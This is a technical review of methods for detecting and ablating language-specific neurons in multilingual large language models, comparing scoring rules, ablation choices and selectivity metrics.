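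Removing neuron $j$ from a feed-forward block takes the term $h_j u_j$ out of the block's output and leaves the other terms unchanged, so the effect can be computed exactly without removing each neuron in turn. Zhao and colleagues use a mask, a matrix with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, to place the activities $h_1, h_2, \dots$ on the diagonal of a matrix, which they multiply by the output matrix $W_2$. Row $j$ of the result is $h_j u_j$, and its length is the importance of neuron $j$ at that position. They call the method parallel language-specific neuron detection because one matrix product scores the whole block.

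The formula can be simplified further. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, write the change over a whole document as the neuron's activities at all positions times its output weights. The size of that change is

$$\mathrm{Imp}_j(c) = \sqrt{\sum_t h_j(t)^2}\;\cdot\;\lVert u_j \rVert_2 .$$

The method ranks each feed-forward neuron by the strength of its activity times the length of its output weight vector. This improves on LAPE because it includes the second factor of the gate and the output weights. But it still leaves out everything that happens in later layers, so Chen and colleagues treat the change in the layer's output as a proxy for the overall effect.

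The method also covers attention, because Zhao and colleagues count any row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron. An attention block computes a query, a key and a value vector at each position. It compares queries with keys to decide how much weight each position gives to the others, and then adds up the values using these weights. A neuron here is one coordinate of these vectors. For a value coordinate the shortcut above still works, since the output is a weighted sum of values. Removing query coordinate $k$ is harder because it changes the weights themselves. It subtracts

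$$\Delta_k = Q_{:,k}\,K_{:,k}^{\top}$$

from the raw comparison scores, which is a table with one entry for every pair of positions. Zhao and colleagues compute the attention weights with and without this table and take the distance between them.

Removing key coordinate $k$ subtracts the same table as removing query coordinate $k$, so query and key neurons always come in pairs with equal scores. With 4,096 coordinates, the tables for a 1,000-token text have about 4 billion entries in total per layer.

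A more serious problem is that this score measures a change in attention weights, while the feed-forward score measures a change in the layer's output, so the same threshold means different things for the two. Chen and colleagues fix this by multiplying the change in the weights by the values.

#### The every-document rule

To count as a French neuron, a neuron must reach a threshold $\epsilon$ on every document in the French corpus:

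$$\{\,N : \mathrm{Imp}(N \mid c) \ge \epsilon \ \text{ for all } c \in C_{\text{French}}\,\}.$$

This is a sensible way to exclude neurons for particular topics, because a neuron that matters only in texts about football will fail on a recipe. However, the rule gets stricter as the corpus grows. Suppose a neuron has a 99.99% chance of passing the threshold on each text, independently of the others. With the 1,000 sentences per language that Chen and colleagues used, it has a 90% chance of passing on all of them. With the 20,000 texts each that Zhao and colleagues used for Chinese, Spanish and Russian, the chance is 14%, and with their 180,000 English texts it is practically zero.

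### The summarisation experiment

Zhao and colleagues tested the detected neurons on XLSum, which asks for a one-sentence summary of a news article. The score is ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary on a scale from 0 to 100. They ablated about 0.13% of all neurons in Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on LLaMA-2, and compared the result with ablating the same number of random neurons:

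| Vicuna-7B | French | Chinese | Spanish | Russian | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 14.2 | 61.1 | 10.4 | 20.8 | 26.6 |
| Random neurons ablated | 14.1 | 61.6 | 10.4 | 20.8 | 26.7 |
| Detected neurons ablated | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Ablating these neurons also cut Mistral-7B's score from 25.8 to 0.21, while ablating random neurons left it at 25.7. The model almost certainly needs these neurons to write summaries in the four languages.

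Zhao and colleagues also conclude that the neurons are language-specific, but this doesn't follow from their results. Their table has no English column and doesn't show how ablating the French neurons affects Chinese. It would look the same if the model needed the detected neurons for all text.

The every-document rule does not compare languages, so a neuron that is important in every French, Chinese and English text qualifies as a neuron for all three languages. LAPE would reject this neuron because it is not specific to any one language.

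### Important for one language or for all of them

The paper's later experiments offer some evidence on this point. They include English, but each ablates the detected neurons in only some of the layers or blocks. When these experiments ablate neurons in all layers at once, the only English results are for random neurons.

Some of these partial sets look fairly specific. When Zhao and colleagues ablated the German neurons in Vicuna's first eight layers, German reading comprehension fell from 50.3% to 40.7%, while English fell only from 57.5% to 55.7%. They chose eight layers over four or six because, on the same test, eight lowered Chinese scores the most and affected English the least. That choice inflates the Chinese result but is less of a problem for German.

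In the middle layers, by contrast, ablating the attention neurons detected on German text lowered Vicuna's accuracy on a commonsense quiz from 57.8% to 34.8% in English, but only from 43.8% to 43.4% in German. Ablating those detected on Spanish text lowered English accuracy to 20.4%, about chance on a five-option test, and Spanish accuracy from 44.3% to 25.0%. Zhao and colleagues take such results as evidence that the middle layers reason in English. Whether or not that is right, neurons whose ablation harms English this much are not specific to German or Spanish.

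In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues test neurons that several languages share, using Mistral and school mathematics problems. Ablating the detected neurons outside the middle layers' attention blocks lowered the average non-English score by 8.0 points and left English unchanged. Sparing the neurons that a language shares with English reduced the non-English drop to 6.1 points, and sparing only those shared by all the languages reduced it to 7.6. The neurons common to all the languages make up 0.02% of the model, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that they are not general-purpose neurons.

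The check is reasonable evidence for the neurons it covers, since English accuracy hardly changed in any of the three runs. But it leaves out the attention neurons in the middle layers, whose removal badly damaged English performance in the other experiments. So the appendix doesn't rule out that general-purpose neurons contributed to the collapse in summarisation.

A later paper by Chen and colleagues, which shares several authors with the earlier one, added the missing comparison to the method. They ran the method on six languages and separated the neurons detected for all six from the rest. Each group made up roughly 0.3% of the model's neurons, so about half of the neurons the rule selects for a language are common to all six. The 0.3% figure is far above 0.02%, perhaps because a corpus of 1,000 sentences makes the rule easier to pass. Ablating either group badly damaged the model, but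 in recent models such as Qwen2.5, ablating the shared neurons often raised perplexity by several orders of magnitude more.

The term "exclusive" is too strong for the remaining neurons. Under the formula, a neuron detected for French, German and English but not for Thai counts as exclusive to each of the first three.

Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, scored individual weights instead of neurons, multiplying each weight by its gradient during training on each language. They used these scores to separate weights that were important across languages from those important mainly for one. Zeroing the top 1% of the shared weights in Qwen2.5-7B raised its perplexity on English Wikipedia text from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, while zeroing the language-specific weights had milder and more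 selective effects. A method that looks for important components without comparing languages is likely to find the shared ones first.

### Tracing the output back with CRANE

CRANE, Le and Li's method, takes the later layers into account by starting from the model's output. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides an output score among the units that produced it. In the simplest version, each unit gets a share in proportion to what it contributed. If three neurons contribute 4, 3 and −1 to an output score of 6, those numbers are their relevance. If the first neuron got its input from two earlier neurons in a ratio of three to one, they receive 3 and 1 of its relevance of 4. The procedure continues back through the layers, with special rules for attention. The total stays at 6 in every layer, a property called the conservation principle.

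A very active neuron that has no influence on the output should receive little relevance. Le and Li compute relevance only for feed-forward neurons and treat attention as a step that mixes information between positions. They add up each neuron's relevance over all the tokens in a sample to get a single number. The numbers from many French samples form the neuron's relevance distribution for French.

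They don't rank neurons by the average of this distribution. They use its kurtosis, a measure of how heavy its tails are:

$$\mathrm{kurtosis}(R) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(R-\mu)^4\big]}{\sigma^4},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. The value is higher if most samples lie close to the mean and a few lie very far from it. CRANE normalises the kurtosis within each layer, selects the neurons above a threshold, and then ablates them to see whether the target language suffers most.

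Le and Li's reason for using kurtosis is that neurons necessary for a language tend to have more concentrated or heavy-tailed relevance in that language. They offer this as an intuition, and the formula gives grounds for doubt. Subtracting the mean and dividing by $\sigma^4$ removes all information about how large the relevance is. Take two invented neurons and 100 French texts:

| Neuron | Relevance in the 100 texts | Mean | Kurtosis |
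|---|---|---|---|
| D | 5 in half of them, 7 in the other half | 6 | 1 |
| E | 0.01 in one of them, 0 in the rest | 0.0001 | 98 |

Kurtosis measures how unevenly a neuron's relevance is spread over the samples, which is close to the opposite of what the every-document rule selects for. Neuron D contributes heavily to every French text but has the lowest possible kurtosis, while neuron E contributes almost nothing and would rank near the top with a kurtosis of 98. Multiplying all of E's values by a million would not change that score.

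Real distributions are rarely this extreme, and ablating CRANE's Vietnamese neurons hurt performance on the Vietnamese exam far more than ablating LAPE's or random ones, which is evidence that CRANE finds neurons that matter for the language. But those were the only two baselines. CRANE wasn't compared with a ranking by average relevance, so its success may come from the relevance scores, with kurtosis adding nothing or even making the selection worse. Le and Li acknowledge that kurtosis is only one possible statistic, and they treat the selected neurons as candidates until the ablation confirms them.

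It is also unclear how much CRANE compares languages before the ablation. The text describes ranking neurons by their concentration in the target language relative to the others, and a figure plots the target language against the others, but the published algorithm applies the threshold only to the target language's score. Under that algorithm, a neuron with heavy-tailed relevance in all three languages would be selected for all three, which might partly explain why ablating the Vietnamese neurons also hurt English.

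### Gradient times activation

The cheapest way to estimate a neuron's effect on the final prediction is to use the gradient of the loss, which training computes anyway. For a neuron with activation $a_j$, the gradient $\partial L / \partial a_j$ tells you how fast the loss changes as the activation changes. Zero ablation changes the activation by $-a_j$. If the slope stayed the same all the way to zero, the loss would change by

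$$L(0) - L(a_j) \approx -a_j\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_j}.$$

The usual score is the absolute value of this product, averaged over the text. One forward pass gives every activation and one backward pass gives every gradient, so the cost hardly depends on the number of neurons. Here are two invented neurons on a French text:

| Neuron | Activation | Gradient of the loss | Estimated rise in loss if ablated |
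|---|---|---|---|
| F | 4.0 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| G | 0.5 | −0.60 | 0.30 |

Neuron F is eight times as active as neuron G, but the prediction barely changes with F's activation. G contributes more than seven times as much to the prediction, so ranking the two by activation puts them in the wrong order.

The best available comparison of such scores is in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. For each of a million prompts, it picks the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B and groups neurons that repeatedly occur together. It then uses ablation to count the prompts for which some group is both necessary and sufficient within at least one layer:

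| Score used to pick neurons | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 9.94% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation times length of output weights | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |

Parallel detection scores a feed-forward neuron at one position by its activation times the length of its output weights. Here that score does no better than activation alone. Both fall slightly below a baseline of 2.91%, obtained by taking the groups found with activation times gradient and shuffling their neurons within each layer. This suggests that parallel detection is missing the effect of later layers. But the prompts are mostly English and the test concerns single predictions, so it doesn't show which score is best at finding neurons for a whole language.

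The gradient score also finds neurons that other researchers had already linked to arithmetic using a method that requires more computation. The 40 highest-ranked neurons in one layer included 17 of the 28 linked to addition and 14 of the 15 linked to questions about weekdays.

#### From important neurons to language neurons

Like parallel detection, a gradient score finds neurons that matter for French, but many of them also matter for other languages. The method therefore needs a separate rule for comparing languages. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (Yin, Gu and Shen, 2025) used one for programming languages. It assigned a neuron to the language with the highest score, provided that score was at least 1.5 times the next highest. A neuron that scores 0.30 for Python and 0.25 for Java is not assigned to any language. If its Java score were 0.20, it would count as a Python neuron.

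The method then keeps the neurons with the largest raw scores, so languages that produce larger activations and gradients get more neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, Python has 4,656 and Go has 315. Some of that gap may reflect the scale of the scores rather than a difference in how the model handles the two languages.

This idea predates today's language models. *Importance-based Neuron Allocation for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2021) used a Taylor expansion, which also underlies the estimate above, to score neurons for each language pair in a translation model. Many neurons were especially important for translating from English into Romanian, but hardly any were for Italian into English. This resembles LAPE's finding that few neurons are specific to English, even though the Taylor method doesn't depend on how often neurons fire.

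*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) applied the gradient score to Chinese and English with only 44 matched sentences per language, 32 for choosing neurons and 12 for testing them. On models with 14 billion parameters or more, the backward pass ran out of memory because it also stored a gradient for every weight. Freezing the weights fixed this without changing the scores, so the method could run on models with up to 72 billion parameters.

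#### Where the estimate goes wrong

The gradient is the slope at the neuron's current activation, while ablation moves the activation to zero. If the loss is flat near the current value but rises steeply closer to zero, the score will be far too low. Because the score also averages absolute values, a neuron whose removal would raise the loss by 0.3 on half the texts and lower it by 0.3 on the other half gets an average score of 0.3, even though ablating it leaves the average loss unchanged.

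Redundancy is harder to deal with, because even a perfect estimate of each single ablation would miss it. For example, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* tests every combination of the six neurons for "an" before a vowel, with the other feed-forward neurons in their layers already ablated, apart from a few that are always on. Removing any one of the six barely changes the prediction. The KL divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the original ones, stays between 0.06 and 0.07. Removing a particular pair raises it to 0.65, and removing one more raises it to 2.20. The gradient search still found all six, because each only had to rank among the top five in its layer. Redundancy varies a lot between groups, though. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence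 from 0.05 to 7.37.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Computation | Text used per language | Units scored | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPE | Forward pass | About 100 million tokens | Feed-forward | Selects neurons that fire but contribute little |
| Parallel detection | Forward pass, plus large tables for attention | From 1,000 sentences to 180,000 texts | Feed-forward and attention | Selects neurons that every language needs |
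| CRANE | Forward pass and backward relevance pass | Enough samples to estimate the tails of a distribution | Feed-forward | Selects neurons with rare spikes of relevance |
| Gradient times activation | Forward and backward pass | As few as 32 sentences | Any unit with an activation | Misses redundant neurons and steep changes far from the current activation |

All four work on unlabeled text. Ablating neurons one at a time would avoid the errors of a linear estimate, but it needs one forward pass per neuron, which means about 352,000 passes over the same text for LLaMA-2-7B's feed-forward blocks.

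The shortcuts can also give different results from direct ablation. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies connections between components, not neurons, and compares a gradient method, a relevance method and a search that tests each connection by ablating it. The two backward-pass methods agreed with each other about ten times as well as either agreed with the ablation search, although all the overlaps were well above chance. Some of the difference arises because the search removes connections one after another, so each decision depends on what it has already removed. Still, agreement between a gradient ranking and a relevance ranking is weak confirmation of either, because the two methods share much of their approximation.

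For language neurons, the choice of ranking score can even change which language seems to have its own neurons. When Wu and colleagues used the gradient score, they found selective damage much more reliably for Chinese than for English. This gap disappeared when they ranked neurons by the difference in activation instead.

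## Ablating the neurons and measuring selectivity

To ablate candidate neurons, a researcher has to decide what value to replace their activations with, where in the feed-forward block to replace them, how many neurons to ablate, which text to test on, and what to compare the damage with. These decisions can affect the result as much as the method used to select the neurons.

### The replacement value

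No activation value in a transformer means "this neuron is absent", so researchers mostly replace the neuron's activation with zero, its average, or a value it took on a different input (resampling). The choice often matters little when an experiment only removes components. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) got results within seven points of each other with the three methods when it removed the components under study. When it instead kept only those components and replaced everything else, 33% of predictions survived with zeros, 5% with averages and 3% with resampled values. So the replacement value probably matters much more for a claim that a set of neurons is sufficient than for a claim that it is necessary.

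*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains how zero and mean ablation differ for attention heads, and the same algebra applies to neurons. Split the activation into its average over some reference text and its deviation from that average on the current input:

$$a_j(x) = \mu_j + \delta_j(x).$$

Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only $\delta_j$. For a language neuron, the effect of mean ablation depends heavily on the reference text used to compute the mean. Suppose a neuron averages 1.0 on French and 0.1 on other languages. Mean ablation could fix it at either value. Fixing it at 1.0 removes only the variation from word to word, so later layers still receive the signal that the text is French. Fixing it at 0.1 removes that signal as well.

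*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* replaces each neuron's activation with its average over the other languages. How often the results differ from those of zero ablation depends on the model. In Qwen3-4B, the two methods give similar results for five of the seven languages, but mean ablation does 2.6 times as much damage as zero ablation for Spanish and about 43 times as much for English.

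#### Does zeroing do little?

Mondal and colleagues argue that setting a neuron's activation to zero does not really deactivate it. As an alternative, they tried setting the activation to its 10th percentile, the value it exceeds 90% of the time on Wikipedia text in the target language. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral Nemo (12 billion) on English examples of two tasks, then tested them in other languages while overriding the activations of those languages' neurons. The tasks were XNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and XQuAD, in which it finds the answer to a question in a passage.

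On XNLI, zeroing barely registers. Over two models, three languages and two ways of choosing neurons, it never lowers accuracy by more than 1.6 points. XQuAD gives a different picture. These are the percentages of answers that match the reference exactly:

| Neurons chosen by | Model | Language | Intact | Zero | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPE | Llama 3.1 | Vietnamese | 41 | 32 | 10 |
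| LAPE | Llama 3.1 | Hindi | 38 | 23 | 37 |
| LAPE | Llama 3.1 | Chinese | 56 | 33 | 33 |
| LAPE | Mistral Nemo | Vietnamese | 39 | 13 | 11 |
| LAPE | Mistral Nemo | Hindi | 38 | 22 | 36 |
| LAPE | Mistral Nemo | Chinese | 47 | 14 | 24 |
| 90th-percentile rule | Llama 3.1 | Vietnamese | 41 | 42 | 36 |
| 90th-percentile rule | Llama 3.1 | Hindi | 38 | 38 | 31 |
| 90th-percentile rule | Llama 3.1 | Chinese | 56 | 55 | 50 |
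| 90th-percentile rule | Mistral Nemo | Vietnamese | 39 | 39 | 0 |
| 90th-percentile rule | Mistral Nemo | Hindi | 38 | 33 | 0 |
| 90th-percentile rule | Mistral Nemo | Chinese | 47 | 48 | 0 |

Zeroing the LAPE neurons lowers scores by 20 points on average, slightly more than the 18 points from setting them to the 10th percentile, and for Hindi zeroing does far more harm in both models. The claim that zeroing does little is therefore wrong for these neurons. It holds only for the neurons that Mondal and colleagues chose with their own rule, where zeroing lowers scores by less than one point on average and setting them to the 10th percentile lowers scores by 24.

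Even there, the larger drop doesn't show that the 10th percentile switches neurons off more completely. In a gated block, setting the activation to zero removes the neuron's term. Any other constant $c$ makes the neuron add $c\,(x \cdot v_j)\,u_j$ at every position, including those where it would normally be inactive. If $c$ is negative, this term has the opposite sign from the neuron's usual contribution when it fires. The 10th percentile therefore adds a new signal, and the collapse to 0% in Mistral Nemo may come from that signal rather than from the loss of the neurons' normal function.

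The contrast between the two tasks comes more from the tasks themselves than from setting the neurons to zero. XNLI has only three possible labels, and a model can often pick the right one from a rough understanding of the sentences. Exact match on XQuAD is very strict and can exaggerate the damage. When Mondal and colleagues fixed Mistral Nemo's Chinese LAPE neurons at their average on Chinese, exact match fell from 47 to 24, but F1, which gives credit for partly correct answers, fell only from 74.9 to 74.0. Setting the neurons to zero lowered F1 to 53.3, so that damage was real. These scores cover only the language whose neurons were overridden, so they are evidence about whether that language needs the neurons, not about whether other languages need them too.

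### Gate activation or gated product

Whether you ablate the gate activation or the gated product matters for mean ablation but not for zero ablation, which removes the neuron's term either way. Fixing the gated product at its average makes the neuron add the same vector at every position, while fixing only the gate activation does not.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* compared mean ablation of the gate with mean ablation of the product on one set of neurons, chosen by the distributions of their products. Ablating the product instead of the gate cut the ratio of on-target to off-target damage from 194 to 97 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 187 to 57 in SmolLM3. According to the paper, this is because a neuron's average product differs much less between languages than its average gate activation (a typical spread of 0.018 versus 0.077), so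 replacing one language's average with another's changes the product less. Since the product is positive only about half the time, its average is probably close to zero, and mean ablation of the product may be close to zero ablation.

### How many neurons, and on which text

Longer lists of neurons tend to look less specific, because a good ranking puts the most specific neurons first. In SmolLM3, raising the share of selected neurons from 1.5% to 5% lowered the selectivity ratio from 146 to 69 for the distribution-aware method and from 10.3 to 8.1 for LAPE. Comparing a short list from one method with a long list from another therefore favours the short one. It helps to repeat the experiment at several list sizes. Wu and colleagues did this for Chinese and found that the effect was stable from 0.05% to 1% of neurons.

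The choice of test text can matter just as much. With the same neurons, model and replacement values, switching from Wikipedia articles to the translated sentences of FLORES raised LAPE's ratio in Llama-3.1-8B from 23 to 41 and the distribution-aware method's from 274 to 641. Wikipedia articles in French and Japanese cover different subjects, and those differences could be mistaken for differences between the languages. FLORES avoids this problem by using the same sentences in every language.

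The change in a model's accuracy can hide how much an ablation disturbs it, because newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones. On the Belebele reading test, mean ablation of the distribution-aware neurons in Llama-3.1-8B turned 612 correct answers in the target languages into wrong ones and 301 wrong answers into correct ones. The net loss was 311 correct answers out of 6,300 questions, which is the reported drop of 4.9 points. In the other languages, the changes nearly cancelled out, with 153 correct answers lost and 161 gained.

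### The selectivity ratio

Let $\Delta_m(N_k)$ be the performance that language $m$ loses when you ablate the neurons of language $k$. With $L$ languages, the selectivity ratio for language $k$ is

$$S_k = \frac{\Delta_k(N_k)}{\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{m \neq k} \Delta_m(N_k)} .$$

The numerator is the on-target damage and the denominator is the average off-target damage. A ratio of 1 means that ablation damages performance on the target language by the same amount as the average for the other languages.

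The scores that GPT-4 gave to LLaMA-2-70B's written answers make a good example, because Tang and colleagues published the full grid for six languages. Ablating the Chinese neurons costs Chinese 1.84 points and the other five languages 0.48 on average, so the ratio is 1.84 divided by 0.48, or about 3.8. The same calculation for all six languages gives:

| Neurons ablated | Loss in the same language | Average loss in the other five | Ratio | Largest loss elsewhere |
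|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.84 | 0.48 | 3.8 | French, 0.63 |
| French | 1.69 | 0.64 | 2.6 | Spanish, 1.22 |
| Indonesian | 1.32 | 0.62 | 2.1 | French, 1.09 |
| Spanish | 1.50 | 0.82 | 1.8 | French, 1.62 |
| Japanese | 1.02 | 0.61 | 1.7 | Chinese, 1.09 |
| Vietnamese | 0.96 | 0.62 | 1.6 | Spanish, 1.02 |

All the ratios are above 1, but when the Spanish, Japanese or Vietnamese neurons are ablated, some other language loses more than the target does. For example, French loses 1.62 points when the Spanish neurons are ablated, while Spanish loses 1.50. The ratio doesn't show this because it averages French with four languages that lose much less.

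Some of these reversals come from the scale. The lowest possible grade is 1, and the intact model scores 2.86 in Japanese, so Japanese can lose at most 1.86 points while Chinese can lose 3.30. Ablating the Japanese neurons removes 55% of what Japanese could lose and 33% of what Chinese could lose. By the same measure, ablating the Spanish neurons hurts Spanish more than French, at 60% and 51%. Only the Vietnamese neurons still hurt another language more than their own, at 41% for Spanish and 36% for Vietnamese.

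You can also use the grid to compare how much each set of neurons harms a given language when ablated. Li and Subramani make this comparison for tasks. Their "specificity gap" is the drop on a task after ablating its own components, minus the average drop on that same task after ablating the components of other tasks. Since the test stays the same, differences in difficulty or scale between tests don't affect the gap. Tang and colleagues' results look much better by this comparison, because each of the six languages loses the most when they ablate its own neurons. For Chinese, the gap is 1.84 minus 0.70, or 1.14 points.

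Of the 720 ways to pair the six sets of neurons with the six languages, the true pairing gives the largest total on-target damage. This would be very unlikely if the language labels were arbitrary, so the sets are clearly related to their languages, though far from exclusive to them. The grid has no scores for English, the language LLaMA-2 knows best, which is a serious gap.

#### What a large ratio can hide

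LAPE's ratio is 2.2 on written answers, pooled over the six languages, and 23 on Wikipedia loss in Llama-3.1-8B. The two results come from different models, replacement values and kinds of measurement. Errors can build up when the model writes its own answer, but when it only predicts existing text, a bad prediction doesn't affect the input for the next one. Ratios from these two kinds of measurement therefore don't belong in the same ranking.

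Very large ratios are also unstable, because the denominator is close to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the 989 neurons that both LAPE and the distribution-aware method select raises the target language's loss by 0.27 and the other languages' loss by 0.001, for a ratio of 203. Ablating the neurons that only the distribution-aware method selects raises the target language's loss slightly more, by 0.30, but the ratio is 75 because the other languages' loss rises by 0.004. The whole gap between the two ratios comes from that 0.003 difference in the other languages' loss, which is too small to notice in practice.

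The selectivity figure also depends on how it is averaged. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports both 198 and 274 for the same neurons on the same Wikipedia text. Adding up the damage over all languages before dividing gives 198, and 274 is probably the average of the separate ratios. If ablation slightly improves performance on the other languages, the ratio becomes negative and is meaningless.

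### LangSpec-F1

Le and Li designed a score that rewards heavy damage as well as selective damage. Let $\Delta_\ell$ be the drop in the target language, $\Delta_{\max}$ the largest drop in any other language, and $S_\ell$ the intact model's score in the target language. Improvements count as a drop of zero. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the definitions are

$$P = \frac{\Delta_\ell}{\Delta_\ell + \Delta_{\max}}, \qquad R = \frac{\Delta_\ell}{S_\ell}, \qquad \text{LangSpec-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

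$P$, called precision, is 0.5 when ablation hurts the target language and the worst-hit other language equally. $R$, or recall, is the share of the target score that the ablation removes. Comparing the target with the worst-hit language instead of an average avoids the problem with Spanish and French.

Take the Vietnamese neurons that CRANE found in LLaMA-2-7B. The intact model scored 37.2% on the Vietnamese exam. Ablating the neurons cost it 14.9 points there, 10.6 in English and 6.5 in Chinese. So

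$$P = \frac{14.9}{14.9 + 10.6} = 0.58, \qquad R = \frac{14.9}{37.2} = 0.40,$$

and LangSpec-F1 is 0.47. That is the highest score in their exam results. The full set of scores is:

| Target language | LAPE | CRANE | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.001 | 0.333 | 0.127 |
| Chinese | 0.034 | 0.078 | 0.153 |
| Vietnamese | 0.000 | 0.475 | 0.060 |

CRANE does well for English and Vietnamese, but its Chinese neurons score half as high as random ones. Ablating its Chinese neurons lowers the Chinese exam score by 1.6 points and the Vietnamese score by 3.8, while ablating random neurons lowers the Chinese score by 3.1. Ablating any of LAPE's three sets changes each score by at most about 1.2 points, usually less than ablating random neurons does.

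A LangSpec-F1 of 0.47 is close to the maximum for this test. A model that had lost all its Vietnamese would still get about 25% by guessing, so an ablation that reduced Vietnamese to that level and affected no other language would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.33, for a LangSpec-F1 of 0.49. Ablating CRANE's "Vietnamese" neurons scores nearly as high even though it also does a lot of damage to English. It removes all of the model's above-chance accuracy in Vietnamese, about two thirds of it in Chinese and half of it in English.

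For the same reason, scores for different languages aren't directly comparable. The English exam starts from 45.8%, so a perfect ablation there would score 0.62. The exams also differ in content. The English and Chinese exams test academic knowledge, and the Vietnamese exam tests reading comprehension, so a neuron that matters for reading a passage in any language could be mistaken for a Vietnamese neuron.

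Le and Li also ablated the same neurons in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the version tuned for conversation, without running the selection again. Ablating the Vietnamese neurons lowers the Vietnamese score by 12.0 points, English by 2.9 and Chinese by 2.2. The effect is much more selective than in the base model, with precision rising from 0.58 to 0.80. LangSpec-F1 nevertheless falls from 0.47 to 0.43 because the drop in Vietnamese is a little smaller, so a reader who saw only this combined score would conclude that the neurons had become less specific.

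#### The same neurons on written answers

Le and Li also tested written answers, using GPT-4o as the judge, and the order of the languages changes. In the base model, CRANE's Chinese neurons score 0.46 and its Vietnamese neurons only 0.13. Ablating the Vietnamese set lowers English performance by 1.10 points and Vietnamese performance by 0.21.

However, the intact base model scores just 1.93 out of 10 in Vietnamese, so its score has little room to fall. The chat model starts at 7.01, and ablating the same neurons lowers its score by 2.07 points in Vietnamese, 1.31 in Chinese and 0.07 in English. This is better evidence that the neurons matter for writing Vietnamese. But random neurons treated as "English neurons" had a LangSpec-F1 of 0.44 on the base model's written answers, not far below CRANE's 0.53, so a high LangSpec-F1 should be compared with a random baseline.

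### Random, layer-matched and displacement-matched controls

Ablating several thousand neurons may hurt a model whichever neurons they are, so the usual control is to ablate the same number of random neurons. In Tang and colleagues' experiment on written answers, ablating random neurons left the average over the six languages almost unchanged and moved individual scores by at most 0.26 points. The off-target losses of 0.5 to 0.8 in the table above are therefore probably not just an effect of the number of neurons ablated.

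Language neurons are spread unevenly over the layers, so a uniform random sample of neurons can be a misleading control. Of the 6,082 French neurons in LLaMA-2-70B, 1,056 are in the second of its 80 layers, where a uniform random sample of the same size would have about 76. If early layers are more sensitive to disturbance in general, ablating the random neurons will do less damage for a reason unrelated to French. A layer-matched control fixes this by drawing as many random neurons from each layer as there are French neurons in it.

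Mean ablation needs a further control. A selection method that looks for large differences between languages will pick neurons that move a long way when one language's average replaces another's, and a big push might do damage anywhere. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* tests this in four steps:

1. For each language, measure how far mean ablation moves the selected neurons, in units of their standard deviation. In Llama-3.1-8B the distance is between 1.6 and 2.2.
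2. Draw the same number of random neurons from each layer, leaving out all neurons that this method or LAPE selected.
3. Shift each random neuron away from its own average on the target language, by the same number of standard deviations and in the same direction.
4. Measure the damage, and repeat with three different random draws.

The random neurons raised the target language's loss by 0.013 on average, about 1% of the 1.198 increase from the selected neurons. They raised the loss in the other languages by the same 0.013, so their effect was not specific to the target. Shifting them half as far raised the loss by 0.006. The results for SmolLM3 were similar, with increases of 0.010 for the random neurons and 1.395 for the selected ones. The gap was widest for Vietnamese, where the selected neurons raised the loss 242 times as much as the random ones, and the ratio was still 21 for Indonesian.

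This is strong evidence that the effect depends on which neurons are shifted and not just on the size of the shift. The shifts aren't quite equal, though, because a standard deviation is a different amount for each neuron. If language neurons vary more than average or have larger output weights, shifting them by the same number of standard deviations changes the residual stream more. Matching the size of the change in the block's output would control for this difference, which seems unlikely to explain a factor of 90 by itself.

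The best control for checking that a set of neurons isn't simply important for everything is another language's set. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) made the same kind of comparison across 46 tasks in four domains: language (mostly grammar and word meaning), formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. In six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, they replaced the activations of the 0.1% of neurons most important for one task with values from a similar problem with a different answer. They then tested the model on all the other tasks.

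Accuracy fell by 25.9% on tasks from the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks from other domains. To check that this wasn't chance, they shuffled the assignments 10,000 times, and the real difference stood out from the shuffled ones in every model. Zero and mean ablation gave similar results. Work on languages could also copy their practice of never counting the damage to the task that supplied the neurons, which prevents a set from scoring well just because it fits the quirks of one dataset.

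### The audit of 17 models

Most studies of language neurons test a handful of models, but Wu and colleagues applied one procedure to 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They tested only Chinese and English. For each language, they ranked neurons by gradient times activation, zeroed the top fraction and measured the loss on held-out sentences. They calculated selectivity as a difference, where others use a ratio. Chinese selectivity is the rise in loss on Chinese minus the rise on English after ablating the Chinese neurons, and English selectivity is the same calculation with the languages swapped.

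Chinese selectivity was positive in all 17 models, and every 95% confidence interval was above zero. It ranged from 1.0 in Qwen3-14B to 9.8 in Llama-3.1-8B, both large changes in loss. On one Chinese sentence, the ablation raised Llama-3.1-8B's loss by 10.7 per token, which multiplied the perplexity by more than 40,000. The loss on a matching English sentence rose by only 0.5.

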